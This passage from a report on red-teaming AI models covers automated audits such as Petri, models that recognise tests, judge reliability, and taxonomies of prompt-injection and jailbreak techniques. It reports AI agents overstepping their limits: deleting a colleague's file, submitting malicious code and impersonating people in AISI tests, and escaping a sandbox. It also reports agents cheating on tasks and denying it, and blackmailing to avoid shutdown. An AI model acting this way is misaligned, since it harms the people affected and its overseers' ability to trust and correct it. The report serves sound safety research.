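Using more seeds can also reveal more kinds of attack, up to a point. When the agent had no filter, 20 independent runs found four types of attack, and 100 runs found many more examples but no new types. These results come from one old model and a small set of tools, so the numbers won't apply to other systems. Testers can still repeat a search with several seeds, with little effort, before they conclude that one method is better or that a target is safe.

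### What people still find

Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed. In most of its training, GPT-Red was given the task, the goal and the place to put the attack. It could search thoroughly for an email that steals notes, but this setup wouldn't lead it to test whether a calendar invitation also reaches the assistant.

The researchers who found EchoLeak had to spot gaps in how Copilot handled links and trusted services. A program that only rewrites the body of an email could have found the instruction to collect confidential data, but probably not a way to send that data out. In principle, an automated agent with access to the whole application could look for such routes, so this limit comes partly from how developers set up the search.

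GPT-Red also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. Human testers make sense for these areas, at least until developers train automated attackers on them more heavily.

People can also produce attacks in large numbers. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times (3.4%). The prizes totaled $171,800, less than $3 per success, not counting the cost of running the contest or the unpaid time of participants who won nothing.

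For its Workspace products, Google collects vulnerabilities from human red-teamers, automated attacks, outside researchers who report faults for a reward, and public disclosures. Its staff reproduce each one and check for duplicates before adding it to a central catalogue. If a human red-teamer found that calendar invitations reach the email assistant, an automated attacker could then search for wordings that make an attack through an invitation succeed.

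## How do testers look for harmful behaviour that no attacker asks for?

Every technique described so far starts with someone who wants the target to misbehave. A model can also deceive its user, cheat at a task or exceed its instructions when nobody wants it to, and a search for jailbreaks may miss this. To look for such behaviour, a tester builds a situation that gives the model an opportunity, and perhaps a motive, to misbehave, then watches what it does.

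Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send the meeting notes to five colleagues, and one delivery fails. When the user later asks whether everyone got them, the assistant can admit the failure or hide it. The tester must not tell the assistant to hide anything, because a false answer would then show only that it follows instructions.

A model can do well on tests that involve an attacker and less well on tests that don't. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection. On Gray Swan's test of cheating at ordinary tasks, the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the Gemini 4 models cheated 8.0% to 19.5% of the time.

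### An automated audit, step by step

Building such situations by hand is slow, since someone has to write the emails, set up the tools and read the results. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source program that hands most of this work to language models. With the failed delivery as the scenario, an audit would go as follows:

1. **Seed.** A researcher describes the scenario in a few sentences of ordinary language, called a seed instruction.
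2. **Set-up.** An auditor model plans the test, writes a system prompt for the target and invents the tools it needs, such as a function that sends mail.
3. **Conversation.** The auditor writes the user's messages. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, including the failed delivery, and it adapts to whatever the target does.
4. **Scoring.** A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as deception towards the user and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy).
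5. **Review.** Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try something else, or write the opening of the target's reply. Both make a transcript of bad behaviour harder to interpret, because rolling back gives the auditor several tries at one scenario, and a target whose reply already opens with a lie may continue it.

For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Average scores for "misaligned behavior" ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44, with lower scores being better. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but its tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicates the comparison.

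Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the next version, which had 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Anthropic's main charts compare the targets on 12 dimensions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. All these models are now old. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models with each other, because a set with more seeds that could elicit deception would produce higher deception scores from the same model.

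Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). It lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic gave control of the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would trust the results. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists over 170 built-in seeds.

### Broad audits and tests of one behaviour

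A broad audit can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but it examines each of them only briefly. If a seed leads a model to lie one time in ten, two runs will show no lie 81% of the time ($0.9^2$).

Suites for a single behaviour repeat their scenarios more often. By early December 2026, Gray Swan had tested 20 models for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

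The agent cheated in between 0.8% of runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

These percentages depend heavily on the tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on a different set of tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming benchmark. A model's cheating rate on a set of test tasks therefore poorly predicts how often it will cheat in real work, but it can still show whether a new version cheats less on the same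 tasks.

The two approaches work well together. A broad audit can turn up a suspicious transcript, and a narrower test can then show how often the behaviour occurs and what causes it. Petri 3.0 connects to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, for this second step.

### Models that recognise a test

Many capable models can detect when they are being tested, and this appears in some models' reasoning. If they behave better as a result, the test makes them look safer than they are.

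Petri 2.0 tried to remove clues that a model was being tested. A classifier checked each of the auditor's moves and triggered a rewrite if the move seemed implausible, and researchers rewrote the seeds with more concrete background. Across the Claude models tested, the median reduction in the rate at which models recognised the test was 21.7% with the rewritten seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. But Anthropic relied on what models stated openly, and had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced unstated recognition.

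Some clues that reveal a test are easier to remove than others. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the environment, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, from clues in the task itself, such as an assistant with unusual authority over sensitive files. Removing clues in the task may also remove the temptation that the test needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports this problem. With better simulated environments, models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks in the test from real use, but when asked, they could still pick out the alignment tests.

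Testers can also borrow the environment from a real product. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average on their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which is some evidence that the less realistic audits had not badly distorted it. But most of the audits still didn't pass as real, so the rate might be different in a fully convincing test.

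Dish, an add-on to Petri 3.0, runs the target inside its real scaffold, the software that supplies a deployed model's prompts and tools. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends Dish for assessing deployed coding agents and ordinary Petri for testing a specific hypothesis across many models.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

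In one experiment, telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. The rate rose if the stated purpose was correct and fell if it was wrong. An agent that thinks it is being tested on persistence might, for example, ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. Testers should therefore record what models think a test is for, as well as how often they mention being tested.

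OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and deployment. Comparing tests with real use seems the most convincing check available, but it works only for behaviour common enough to appear in the records.

### Contrived scenarios

Even a model that believes a scenario is real may be reacting to something artificial in it. In Petri's pilot, Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations, gave them routine work such as summarising documents, and put evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Several models tried to report what they found without asking anyone. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects the models were following the pattern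 of a story more than trying to prevent harm.

To find out what drove the behaviour, Anthropic changed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the model's explicit freedom to act had the largest effect overall, with GPT-5's average whistleblowing score falling from about 0.25 to under 0.05. The original scenario was therefore fairly close to an instruction to blow the whistle, and the result is weak evidence of how an assistant with ordinary permissions would behave.

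Making a scenario subtler can also make its results harder to interpret. When Petri 2.0 moved the opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material, several models took fewer actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity. A tester who saw only the lower score would have thought these models were behaving well.

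Anthropic advises people who write seeds to read the transcripts and revise their seeds. It also suggests trying drafts on an older model that misbehaves more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If even that model behaves well, the seed may offer no real temptation to misbehave.

Extreme scenarios can still be useful because they show that a harmful behaviour is possible, though not how common it would be in ordinary work. Earlier experiments found models that would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

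### Judges that misread transcripts

A judge has to decide what the target did and often also whether it meant to. If the email assistant tells the user that all five colleagues got the notes, it may have lied or it may have overlooked the error message, and the judge may not be able to tell which from the transcript.

Asking a model whether it misbehaved is not much help. In July 2026, AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A judge that relied on the models' accounts would have missed much of the cheating, so the record of tool calls and changed files is better evidence.

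For some tasks, software can check that record. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could pass dishonestly, for instance by editing the files that tested their code. It compared a model judge with human reviewers, a program that detected edits to the test files, and extra tests hidden from the agents. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. This is encouraging for detecting cheating at programming, where the evidence is usually in the files, but it doesn't show that a judge can recognise deception in conversation.

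Petri 2.0 used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which reduces the influence of any one model's errors. Two of the judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also targets, so they scored their own transcripts. Averaging the scores can't correct a mistake that all three judges make, and Anthropic still recommends reading the transcripts carefully alongside the scores.

### Unsanctioned actions during AISI's tests

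In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had taken action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks over 122 runs. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

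In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent apparently mistook a public software project for part of the challenge. It submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the maintainers under invented names. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, it also created a second account and posed as another person to endorse the code. A human reviewer rejected the code and AISI found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

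AISI set out to measure hacking ability, and nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The test design contributed to the behaviour in some runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

People disagree about whether such incidents show that a model is misaligned, because the agents may have thought their victims were simulated. Anthropic called incidents in its own tests "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a view that *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* disputes. AISI's evidence on what its agents believed is mixed. For anyone running a test, the danger is much the same either way. Models that encounter many simulations may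 well mistake a real person for a simulated one, so a model's belief that it is being tested, whether right or wrong, could cause harm as well as distort results.

The activity started on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to watch tests as they run, require a reason for any internet access, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also wants testers to limit in advance what an agent could do if it exceeded its remit.

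Cutting off internet access may not be enough to contain an agent during testing. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents escaped an offline test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

These precautions are somewhat at odds with making tests realistic. In an ordinary Petri audit, the auditor invents every tool result, so an email the target sends reaches nobody. Dish uses real software, by default inside an isolated container. A realistic test of the email assistant could similarly use the real product with invented contacts and a mail server that records outgoing messages without delivering them.

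## How can several hundred techniques be arranged?

The techniques described so far are only a sample, and the largest catalogues list several hundred. A catalogue groups similar techniques, but what counts as similar depends on its axis, the property it sorts by. A catalogue sorted by construction would group a fake error message in an email with the same message on a web page, while one sorted by delivery would separate them. The choice of axis therefore affects which gaps a tester will notice.

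### Lists, trees, grids and labels

The simplest arrangement is a flat list, which anyone can use as a checklist. Damianakis and Psounis examine a list of 27 strategies from a public contest in attacking AI agents. They include inventing the agent's chain of thought, inventing messages between the user and the assistant, and forging the output of a tool. Each strategy is specific enough to try straight away. But the list doesn't show that these three examples all fake the source of the text, so a tester who tried them might overestimate how many different ideas they had covered.

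A tree sorts techniques into groups and subgroups. Users can start with a broad category and narrow it down, and counting is easy because each entry has exactly one place. But each split separates techniques that are alike in some other way. If a tree for the email assistant splits attacks first by delivery and then by construction, fake error messages appear separately under emails, web pages and shared documents. Reversing the order puts the fake error messages together but separates the email attacks.

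A grid arranges techniques by two properties of equal weight, one for the rows and one for the columns. Empty cells are useful because they make people ask whether a combination is impossible or just untried. However, a grid shows only those two properties, so very different attacks can share a cell.

A catalogue can also keep several separate lists and label each attack from all of them. For example, the 34 construction techniques in PIAtlas, the seven delivery routes listed earlier for the email assistant, and four possible goals make 952 combinations ($34 \times 7 \times 4$). A tree with a place for every combination would need 952 entries, whereas the three lists need only 45 labels. An eighth delivery route would add 136 entries to the tree but only one label to the lists. But the lists don't show which combinations make sense (a voice message can't contain invisible characters, for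 example) or which are worth a tester's time.

### What makes a scheme usable

A catalogue of any structure is easier to use if each split is based on a single question. Otherwise the same planted email can fit several entries at once.

The boundaries also have to be clear enough for two people to file the same attack in the same place. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), one of the schemes that Damianakis and Psounis examined, has ten patterns, including "superior model", "sudo mode" and "simulate jailbreaking". A prompt telling the model that it now runs in a special mode without restrictions could plausibly go under any of these three.

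Finally, an entry has to be specific enough to act on. Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting their large entry for image perturbations into gradient-based, diffusion, patch and typographic attacks. A tester can't tell from the current entry whether to compute tiny changes to the pixels or write words on a picture. Sixty of the catalogue's entries are such catch-alls, each covering at least ten attacks.

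Smaller entries are harder to keep distinct, though. When two experts independently classified the same 115 attacks using this catalogue, they agreed on the grid cell (out of 24) for 86% of the attacks but on the entry (out of 507) for only 70%.

### 507 entries in a tree and a grid

Iyer and colleagues published their catalogue in May 2026. It covers attacks on models already in use and leaves out attacks on training. Most of its 507 entries come from research papers. The team arranged the entries twice, first as a tree with six main categories.

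| Category | Entries | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 316 | Goal: getting past safety training |
| Attack generation | 77 | Search method: how someone finds an attack |
| Prompt injection | 47 | Delivery: instructions arrive in outside data |
| Information disclosure | 35 | Goal: extracting private data |
| Service disruption | 26 | Goal: making the system slow, costly or useless |
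| Decoding manipulation | 6 | Access: interfering with how the model generates text |

The right-hand column shows that the first split is based on at least four different questions. Iyer and colleagues designed the tree to follow how researchers study and publish attacks, so it is probably a good guide to the literature, but it is less convenient for planning a test. Attacks that use images, audio or video are divided between jailbreaking, with 48 entries, and prompt injection, with eight. The jailbreaking category also contains 36 entries on unauthorised actions, such as misusing a tool's permissions, which have little to do with getting a model to say forbidden things.

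The grid avoids some of these problems. Its four columns below are the attacker's possible targets, which Iyer and colleagues based on STRIDE, a standard list of threats in software security. STRIDE covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team dropped spoofing and repudiation (denying that one did something) as inapplicable to attacks on a model in use. The other side of the grid groups techniques by the defence they get past, and the team defines each group by an ideal defence that would stop it. (The original has the targets as rows and the techniques as columns.)

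| Technique | Ideal defence that would stop it | Safety bypass | Tool hijacking | Data theft | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | The model always ranks instructions correctly | 78 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Persuasion | Safety training withstands social manipulation | 108 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Obfuscation | The model decodes every form of text | 125 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures work equally well on text, images and sound | 53 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
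| Indirect injection | The model never confuses outside data with instructions from the system or user | 0 | 45 | 0 | 4 |
| Model internals | The model's architecture resists tampering and leaks | 13 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| Total | | 377 | 68 | 35 | 27 |

Iyer and colleagues separate safety bypass from tool hijacking by asking whether the attack succeeds when the model outputs something or when it does something. An attack that gets a model to write malware is a safety bypass, while one that gets it to run the malware is a hijacking. The rule is useful because a content filter may stop harmful text, but stopping harmful actions takes access controls or a sandbox (an isolated place to run programs).

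The output-or-action rule also leaves the boundary between tool hijacking and data theft unclear. When the email assistant sends the meeting notes to an outsider, a tester could call the attack tool hijacking because the assistant takes an action, or data theft because the attacker wants the notes.

The email attack also shows that a cell can be empty even though the attack has been tried. If the attack is filed as data theft through indirect injection, it falls in a cell with no entries. Iyer and colleagues call this cell a gap in the literature, although they place the data-theft tests of two existing benchmarks in it. EchoLeak would belong there too. The cell is probably empty because the team filed the relevant entries under hijacking, which has 45 of the 49 entries for indirect injection.

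They give two other explanations for the five empty cells. Some are empty because the team filed the matching attacks elsewhere. For instance, their collection includes altered video that makes a model produce more than 200 times as many tokens, yet the cell for cross-modal disruption is empty. Other cells are for attacks that must get past two defences. For example, a planted email that makes the assistant write forbidden content has to pass as an instruction and then overcome the model's safety training. The grid allows only one technique per entry, so it has no natural place for this combination.

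That restriction also matters for ordinary attacks, since most of them combine techniques. An email that cites a records policy and is written partly in French uses persuasion, obfuscation and indirect injection. If a tester files every such email under indirect injection, the grid no longer shows how their wording differs.

### Why 377 entries share one row

Nearly three quarters of the entries fall under safety bypass. Iyer and colleagues attribute this to researchers' focus on jailbreaking. The trend supports their explanation, since safety bypass fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, as research on agents grew.

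The way the team built the grid also contributes. The tree has only 316 entries under jailbreaking, so at least 61 of the 377 must come from the tree's other categories. Many of these are probably search methods. The grid has no separate place for search methods, so the team files each one by the kind of attack it produces, and most of the well-known ones produce jailbreaks. The six catch-all entries that absorbed the most new attacks are all in this row, and four of them are search methods.

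The total also depends on how finely people divide each kind of attack. Researchers can easily invent and name another cipher or persuasive story, so obfuscation and persuasion account for 233 of the 377 entries. Service disruption has only 27 entries, but one of those attacks could cost a company more than dozens of new ciphers. The number of entries in a cell is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it deserves.

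### PIAtlas as a catalogue

PIAtlas is also a tree, but it sorts by construction at every level and leaves out delivery, goal and search method. Its six classes are the mechanisms by which wording changes a model's behaviour. Below them are 34 techniques, then 131 sub-techniques.

Damianakis and Psounis split each class by asking one question. For false situations, they ask which part of the situation the attacker has replaced: the model's identity, the system it runs on, the world around it or the activity it is taking part in. For obfuscation, they ask which layer of the text has changed, such as its characters, its language or the order of its pieces, or what the attacker has added to mask it. Sub-techniques are recognisable forms of a technique that have already appeared in public sources. For example, the sub-techniques of claiming authority include posing as an insider, imitating an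 official notice and claiming that somebody has given consent.

To count as a technique in PIAtlas, a feature must be visible in the text and change how the request is built without changing the request itself, its delivery or the search method. It must also affect the model that carries out the instruction, and no existing technique may already cover it. These conditions exclude some things that a red team would still want to test. For example, PIAtlas excludes a note in the planted email telling a content filter that the message is safe, because the note acts on the filter and not on the assistant.

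Labels in PIAtlas apply to pieces of text, so a whole attack can have several. Each label belongs to the shortest stretch of text that changes one thing. Suppose the planted email looks like a notice from the mail application, cites a records policy, forbids the assistant to ask for approval and requests that it send the notes. The formatting of the notice gets a label for faking the source, the policy gets one for giving a reason, the ban gets one for constraining the response, and the request gets one for the instruction. Damianakis and Psounis compare this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table but a molecule can contain several elements.

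Labelers work in a fixed order. They decode any hidden text first, because they can't judge the rest of the message until they can read it. They label the instruction last, since every injection contains one. Many of the remaining difficulties involve pairs of similar moves, and PIAtlas has written rules for these.

| Similar moves | How PIAtlas files them |
|---|---|
| Giving the model a new identity; claiming a role oneself | Situation; reason to comply |
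| Inventing something the assistant has already said; dictating what it says next | Apparent source; form of the response |
| Arguing that the model shouldn't refuse; forbidding it to refuse | Reason to comply; form of the response |
| Calling the order important; claiming a real deadline | Instruction; reason to comply |
| Asking the model to translate a request; writing the request in another language | Instruction; obfuscation |
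| Using invisible characters; using white text on a white background | Obfuscation; outside PIAtlas, as delivery |

Most of these decisions depend on which part of the text the attacker changed, but the last pair depends on what reaches the model. White text usually arrives as ordinary words that only a human reader would miss, while invisible characters change the text the model receives.

Some of the finer rules look arbitrary. A request for a story containing the forbidden output goes under the situation, but a request for a report containing it goes under the instruction. Both hide the output inside a larger piece of writing, and it isn't obvious that a model would treat them differently. The rule still has some value because people who follow it will file the same text in the same place, which makes their results comparable even if the boundary doesn't match anything inside the model.

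### MITRE ATLAS and the stages of an attack

Security teams often need to know how an attack unfolds. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, built ATLAS around the stages of an attack, using the same format as its older catalogue, ATT&CK. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes its main parts. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as gaining access or getting data out. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version. ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations, which are measures against them, and to case studies of attacks that used them.

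EC-Council, which trains security staff, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies in ATLAS. The technique count may include sub-techniques, because an online guide, *MITRE ATLAS*, gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for a version from early 2026.

The attack on the email assistant involves several entries in ATLAS. Writing the message comes under prompt crafting, getting the assistant to read it under indirect prompt injection, and sending the notes under exfiltration through an agent's tools. Listing these steps separately shows a defender several points at which to interrupt the attack. A company could also start from one of ATLAS's case studies, such as the one on data theft through Slack's AI, then look up the techniques involved and the mitigations for each.

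ATLAS also labels techniques by maturity, independently of the stage of the attack. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced this "technique maturity" field, which records how strong the evidence is that a technique has been used. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in research. Cunningham (2026) reports that users can now filter techniques by maturity. A tester with little time might use this filter to start with attacks that have already happened outside the laboratory.

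ATLAS gives much less detail about wording. When Damianakis and Psounis reviewed its entries for language models and agents, they found construction covered in only three named techniques and a list of strategies under jailbreaking. That list includes role play, fiction and fixed output formats, each of which PIAtlas divides further. A tester who planned from ATLAS alone could try one role-play prompt, mark the jailbreak entry as tested and never try the other strategies in it.

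ATT&CK shows that sorting by stage can work on a larger scale. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's section on company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026. But people dispute the boundaries between stages. In April 2026, MITRE split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, for hiding from security tools, and Defense Impairment, for breaking them. SCYTHE, a security company, argues that the combined tactic had made it harder for defenders to set priorities. Defenders need better detection to find an attacker who is hiding, but if the attacker has switched off the detector, they first need to notice that it has stopped working.

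### One nonsense suffix in three catalogues

GCG, the gradient search described earlier, produces nonsense suffixes that the three catalogues file in different places.

| Catalogue | Where the attack goes | Property that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues' tree | Attack generation, among gradient-based methods | How somebody found the string |
| Iyer and colleagues' grid | Safety bypass through obfuscation | The target and the defence bypassed |
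| PIAtlas | Obfuscation, as a non-semantic sequence | What the string looks like |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak, whose description mentions algorithmic generation | What the attack achieves for the attacker |

Each placement is useful for a different purpose. Someone deciding whether an outsider could run the attack needs to know that the search requires a model's weights, while someone building a filter needs to know that the result looks like gibberish. A security team investigating an incident may care mainly that the model's safeguards have failed.

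Iyer and colleagues record a method and its product separately, with GCG as one attack group and the "adversarial suffix" as another, so that the same thing isn't counted twice when a paper mentions both. PIAtlas leaves out the method, so a string generated by GCG would get the same label if a person had typed it by hand.

Both catalogues classify the GCG suffix as obfuscation, which is questionable. By Iyer and colleagues' definition, an ideal defence against obfuscation is a model that decodes every form of text, but a GCG string usually contains no hidden message, and the harmful request may appear next to it in plain English. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that GCG searches for a string that forces the model to begin its response agreeably, a mechanism they call constraining the response. They still label the string by its appearance, because anyone can check that from the text.

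The difference would affect how a developer responds. A perplexity filter, which fits the obfuscation label, might catch the suffix but would probably miss a fluent sentence with the same effect on the model's opening words. A check on the model's output could stop both.

PIAtlas covers only prompt injections, so the same suffix sent to a model with no system prompt is not included. ATLAS includes jailbreaks, and if the suffix arrived in a planted email, the attack would also count as indirect prompt injection.

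### What 44 other schemes sort by

Damianakis and Psounis wanted to know whether other researchers had already sorted attacks by construction. They collected 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels published between 2022 and September 2026, and compared all 1,488 categories in them with PIAtlas. Of these categories, 779 described construction at least in part. The other 709 described other things, such as the attacker's goal, the route of delivery, the stage of the attack or the access it required.

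Nearly half the categories therefore don't describe how an attack is built. NIST's scheme combines the attacker's objectives with the capabilities needed to pursue them. OWASP, a software security organisation, describes injections by where they arrive, how they spread and whether they are encoded. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) groups attacks by how they were generated, so most handwritten ones go under "manual template". That is reasonable for comparing how much automation attacks needed, but it puts a fake system message and an emotional plea in the same category.

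The schemes also omit some kinds of construction more often than others. Damianakis and Psounis's main comparison covers 29 of the 44 schemes, and only eight of those have a category for using formatting to fake a text's source. ATLAS is one of the eight, but NIST and OWASP are not. Yet about three quarters of the sampled attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest used this method. A team that took its checklist from one of the other 21 schemes might not think to test it.

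None of the 1,488 categories required a seventh class in PIAtlas, but the first class accepts any instruction, including a plain command, so an unusual attack will nearly always fit somewhere. The same people designed PIAtlas and sorted the categories, and others might have found more that didn't fit. The comparison is stronger evidence that existing schemes mix different properties than that six is the right number of classes.

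### One axis or several?

A single axis is best for a controlled comparison, in which testers change only the wording of the planted email. PIAtlas lists constructions they can try. If the list also included "shared document" and "delete a calendar entry", moving from one item to the next could change several things at once.

A single axis also keeps a catalogue from growing with every new product. An assistant that reads calendar invitations gives attackers a new delivery route, but they can use the same fake notices and claims of authority there. A catalogue that combined delivery with construction would need a new set of entries for invitations.

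However, the properties affect one another. Wang and colleagues moved attack texts from tool results to tool descriptions, where the texts almost always failed, apparently because they didn't say when to act. PIAtlas classifies an instruction that waits for a condition as a construction, so that construction seems to matter much more in tool descriptions than in tool results.

One axis is often not enough to understand real incidents. Four of the 13 incidents discussed earlier have only the instruction label, so a catalogue of constructions puts them in the same class. Yet the attackers put their text in four different places: a Reddit page, a comment in source code, the visible text of a web page, and a document that the user asked an assistant to analyse. A company would need to check a different part of its software for each.

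Several axes work better in these cases, if each has its own list. Damianakis and Psounis do something like this in the attack collection they released with PIAtlas. Each record has separate fields for whether the injection was direct or indirect, whether a person or a program wrote it, and what kind of application it targeted. The catalogue doesn't need a separate entry for fake tool results that arrive indirectly, because a user can search for that combination.

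More labels require more information, though. A security team that discovers the planted email can tell from the text how it was constructed, and can usually work out how it arrived. But the team may not be able to tell whether the attacker wrote it by hand or ran a search on an open model, so it may have to leave the search method blank. If a catalogue required an answer, people would guess, and the counts of search methods would be unreliable.

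## How is a catalogue of techniques built and kept current?

The techniques in a catalogue depend on where people looked for them. Compilers have used interviews, contests, research papers, reported incidents and reasoning about how models work, and each source tends to miss different attacks.

### Where the entries come from

Interviews can reveal what attackers think they are doing, which their attack texts often don't show. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been getting language models to misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The researchers asked participants to share their screens and explain their choices while attacking a model. They derived 12 strategies and 35 techniques from about 27 hours of video.

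The researchers started by interviewing the most active people in online discussions, asked each one to suggest others, and stopped when new interviews added little to their categories. But people who recommend one another probably also share techniques, so hearing the same answers repeatedly is only moderate evidence that the list was complete. The method also misses people who keep their attacks secret, and the interviews took place too early to reveal much about agents.

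Contests show what people do as well as what they say they do, and they record failures. However, the organisers' tasks influence which attacks people try. Inie and colleagues raise this concern about HackAPrompt, an early contest in which the goal was almost always to make a model output one fixed sentence. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 students two hours each and set nine tasks, such as eliciting gender bias or getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The students attacked the model by chatting with it, so they had no reason to think of planting an email. The team built its catalogue by refining published schemes using the students' 1,364 conversations, so the catalogue may have inherited gaps from those schemes.

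Research papers describe many attacks, but a trick may circulate online long before anyone writes a paper about it. Iyer and colleagues checked 100 of the attack attributions in their catalogue and found 72 correct, 14 ambiguous and 14 wrong. Many of the wrong ones credited the first academic paper to study a trick that an online community had invented.

Incidents provide the best evidence that an attack matters outside the laboratory. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped patterns of attack on the agent OpenClaw to techniques in ATLAS, then looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. But some attacks may go unrecorded because victims don't notice or report them. Contributors also influence what a catalogue contains. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) acknowledges help from 16 organisations, including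 five banks, so ATLAS probably reflects the concerns of large companies better than those of individual users.

Reasoning from how models work can suggest attacks that nobody has reported. Damianakis and Psounis derived the six classes of PIAtlas by asking what a model has to decide before it acts on an instruction. If they misidentified those decisions, the classes may be wrong too. They also consulted documented attacks, which reduces this risk but means the classes are not an independent prediction of what attackers do.

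### From 932 papers to 2,521 attacks

Iyer and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read 932 papers from Promptfoo's LLM Security Database, an index of attacks and vulnerabilities. For each paper, the model listed every specific attack mentioned, with a description, an example, and whether the paper presented the attack as new. It had to skip defences, measurements and broad labels such as "adversarial attacks". It also had to skip ingredients such as base64, unless the paper treated them as attacks in themselves. This produced 6,366 mentions from 863 papers. The other 69 contained no attacks that met these criteria.

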